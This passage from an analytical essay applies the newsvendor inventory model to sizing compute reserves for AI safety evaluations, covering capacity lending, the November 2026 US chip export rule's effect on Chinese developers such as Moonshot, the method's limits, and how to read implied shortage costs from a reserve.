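The developer can afford a larger reserve if it lends idle machines to other teams. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a version of this. *Amazon EC2 announces interruptible Capacity Reservations* (2025) describes how a customer can temporarily lend reserved capacity to other work in the same organisation, such as data analysis or training, and take it back for critical operations. AWS says the borrower gets two minutes' warning, so the arrangement suits jobs that save their progress often. It would be a poor fit for a training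 run that needs thousands of chips at once, since losing a few could stop the whole run.

Suppose a borrowed unit does work worth 0.8. An idle unit then costs only 0.2, and the rule gives:

F = 9 ÷ 9.2 ≈ 97.8%

reserve = 100 + 2.02 × 30 ≈ 161 units

Lending therefore lets a developer justify a reserve 23 units larger, which raises the chance of having enough from 90 percent to almost 98. Other teams can use the machines in most weeks. A developer that runs its compute as one fungible pool, as Anthropic does, already has much of what it needs to set up such lending.

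The same reasoning applies to people, perhaps more strongly. An evaluation engineer with no release to test can repair old tests or build new ones, so keeping spare engineers costs much less than their salaries suggest, though most companies would consider a team with that much slack overstaffed.

### The chip rule of November 2026

Supply management tools were designed for sudden shocks like the one that hit Chinese developers on 19 November 2026. That day the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports for the US Commerce Department, restricted their access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. Export controls already kept such chips out of China, but Chinese companies had been able to rent them elsewhere.

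Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to an overseas data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold for "significant" is an aggregate processing score of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a very small cluster by frontier standards. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and BIS will decide each case individually.

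ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of the compute it can use for frontier models. ChinaTalk calls its figures illustrative and doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter quoted in a Reuters report, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). The forecast dates from a week after the rule took effect and assumes a complete cutoff. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, has already missed its planned November date for a flagship model, according to the same report. But one source attributed that delay partly to American companies'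 success in stopping rivals from training on their models' answers, so it doesn't show the effect of a chip shortage alone.

Moonshot's existing overseas suppliers can carry on for up to 90 days without a licence. Even before the rule, customers who ordered large servers with Chinese chips had reportedly waited up to six months. If Moonshot ordered such servers on the first day and no supplier got a licence, it could be short of compute for about three months. Licences, stockpiled chips or weak enforcement would shorten the gap, and servers that could run its models but not train them would fill only part of it.

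Nothing appears to be publicly known about the rule's effect on Moonshot's safety work. Slower releases could give its testers twice as long with each model, but the company could also take compute away from testing to keep training on schedule. It also needs chips to serve customers. When it launched Kimi K3 in 2026, demand strained its capacity so much that it stopped accepting new subscriptions within 48 hours. To tell whether testers gained time or lost compute, outsiders would need to know how much compute Moonshot's evaluations used before and after the rule, not just how many chips the company lost.

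### Where the methods fail

The most serious difficulty with the newsvendor rule is estimating the cost of a missing unit. A company that runs out of ordinary goods can look up the cost of past shortages or the price of an emergency purchase. Chinese buyers reportedly paid $2.8 million for a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips that sold for about $600,000 elsewhere, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Being one rack short therefore cost them about $2.2 million. A danger that a missing test would have revealed has no market price, and a developer can't estimate its cost from past records, because a catastrophe may never have happened.

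Demand is also harder to forecast than the bell curve suggests. A newsvendor can learn from sales on hundreds of similar mornings, while a developer has perhaps ten earlier releases, each of a less capable model. If a new generation of models raises the average need from 100 units to 150, a reserve of 138 is enough only 35 percent of the time. If the average stays at 100 but the standard deviation doubles from 30 to 60, the developer needs 177 units to be 90 percent sure of having enough. The developer should base its forecast on the model it is about to test, for example by running a few of the longest tasks on an early version and scaling up the result.

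Reserves and backups work best when only one company is in trouble. Simchi-Levi and colleagues note that a supplier that fails one customer may have failed several, all of whom then turn to the same backup. Chinese developers are in this position. They had ordered more than six million of one Nvidia card that the export rules allow, but Nvidia could reportedly make only about three million in 2027. Tom's Hardware also reports that Nvidia has told cloud providers to keep at least 51 percent of their services for non-Chinese companies, so the capacity Chinese developers could rent instead was shrinking too.

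The November rule, however, left data centres elsewhere in Asia with unused capacity, which their owners began offering to American customers. A shortage for Moonshot could therefore make chips easier for OpenAI to find. A developer choosing a backup should ask which single event could cut off both suppliers. Using clouds in two countries protects against a fire at one of them, but the same export rule could make both unavailable.

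Lent capacity may not come back. In the example with 161 units, a safety team that normally uses 100 lends out 61. Suppose a difficult release needs 150, but the training managers return only 30 because they have their own deadline. The team then has 130 units and is 20 short. If it had kept just 138 units and lent none, it would have been only 12 short. Lending justifies a larger reserve only if the team can take the machines back without asking, as AWS's system allows, and no executive can overrule it. OpenAI's executives routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests for extra chips, and they would have had the same motive to refuse to return borrowed ones. A developer could test whether lent machines come back by recalling all of them once a month, unannounced.

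### Working backwards from the reserve

A formula whose main input is unknown may seem useless, but it also works in reverse. Olivares, Terwiesch and Cassorla (2008), in *Structural Estimation of the Newsvendor Model*, used reservations of operating-room time to estimate costs that nobody could observe directly. If planners reserve a lot of time, they are acting as though running over is expensive. For a developer, the implied cost of a missing unit is:

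Cu = Co × F ÷ (1 − F)

With the earlier example's demand and an idle cost of 1, each possible reserve corresponds to a different assumption about how bad a shortage would be.

| Reserve | Chance that it is enough | Implied cost of a missing unit |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 31% | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50% | 1 |
| 138 | 90% | 9 |
| 160 | 98% | 43 |
| 190 | 99.9% | 740 |

An executive who approves 85 units is treating a missing unit of safety testing as only 0.4 times as bad as an idle one. Few executives would defend that ratio to their board, but without the calculation they could approve the same budget and call it prudent. Directors can agree that 0.4 is too low even if they can't say whether the right ratio is 20 or 60.

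The table also suggests that a rough estimate of the unknown cost is enough. Suppose an idle unit costs $10,000 and a missed danger would do $100 billion of harm. If each missing unit raises the chance of that harm by one in ten million, its expected cost is $10,000, and the best reserve is 100 units. At one in a million the reserve is 140, and at one in 100,000 it is 170, so changing the guess by a factor of 100 changes the reserve by a factor of only 1.7. This result depends on the bell curve, which makes very high demand rare. If demand can suddenly double, the differences are larger.

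A developer can avoid much of the guesswork by deciding never to release a model with tests missing. Unlike a hospital, it can usually postpone its own demand. A missing unit then causes a delay instead of a possible catastrophe, and a finance department can estimate what a delay costs. If each day of delay costs $20 million and a missing unit adds a quarter of a day, being one unit short costs $5 million. An idle unit costs $50,000, so the ratio is 100 to 1, and the rule gives a reserve of about 170 units. The company would want that reserve for purely commercial reasons, provided its executives believed that the launch really would wait.
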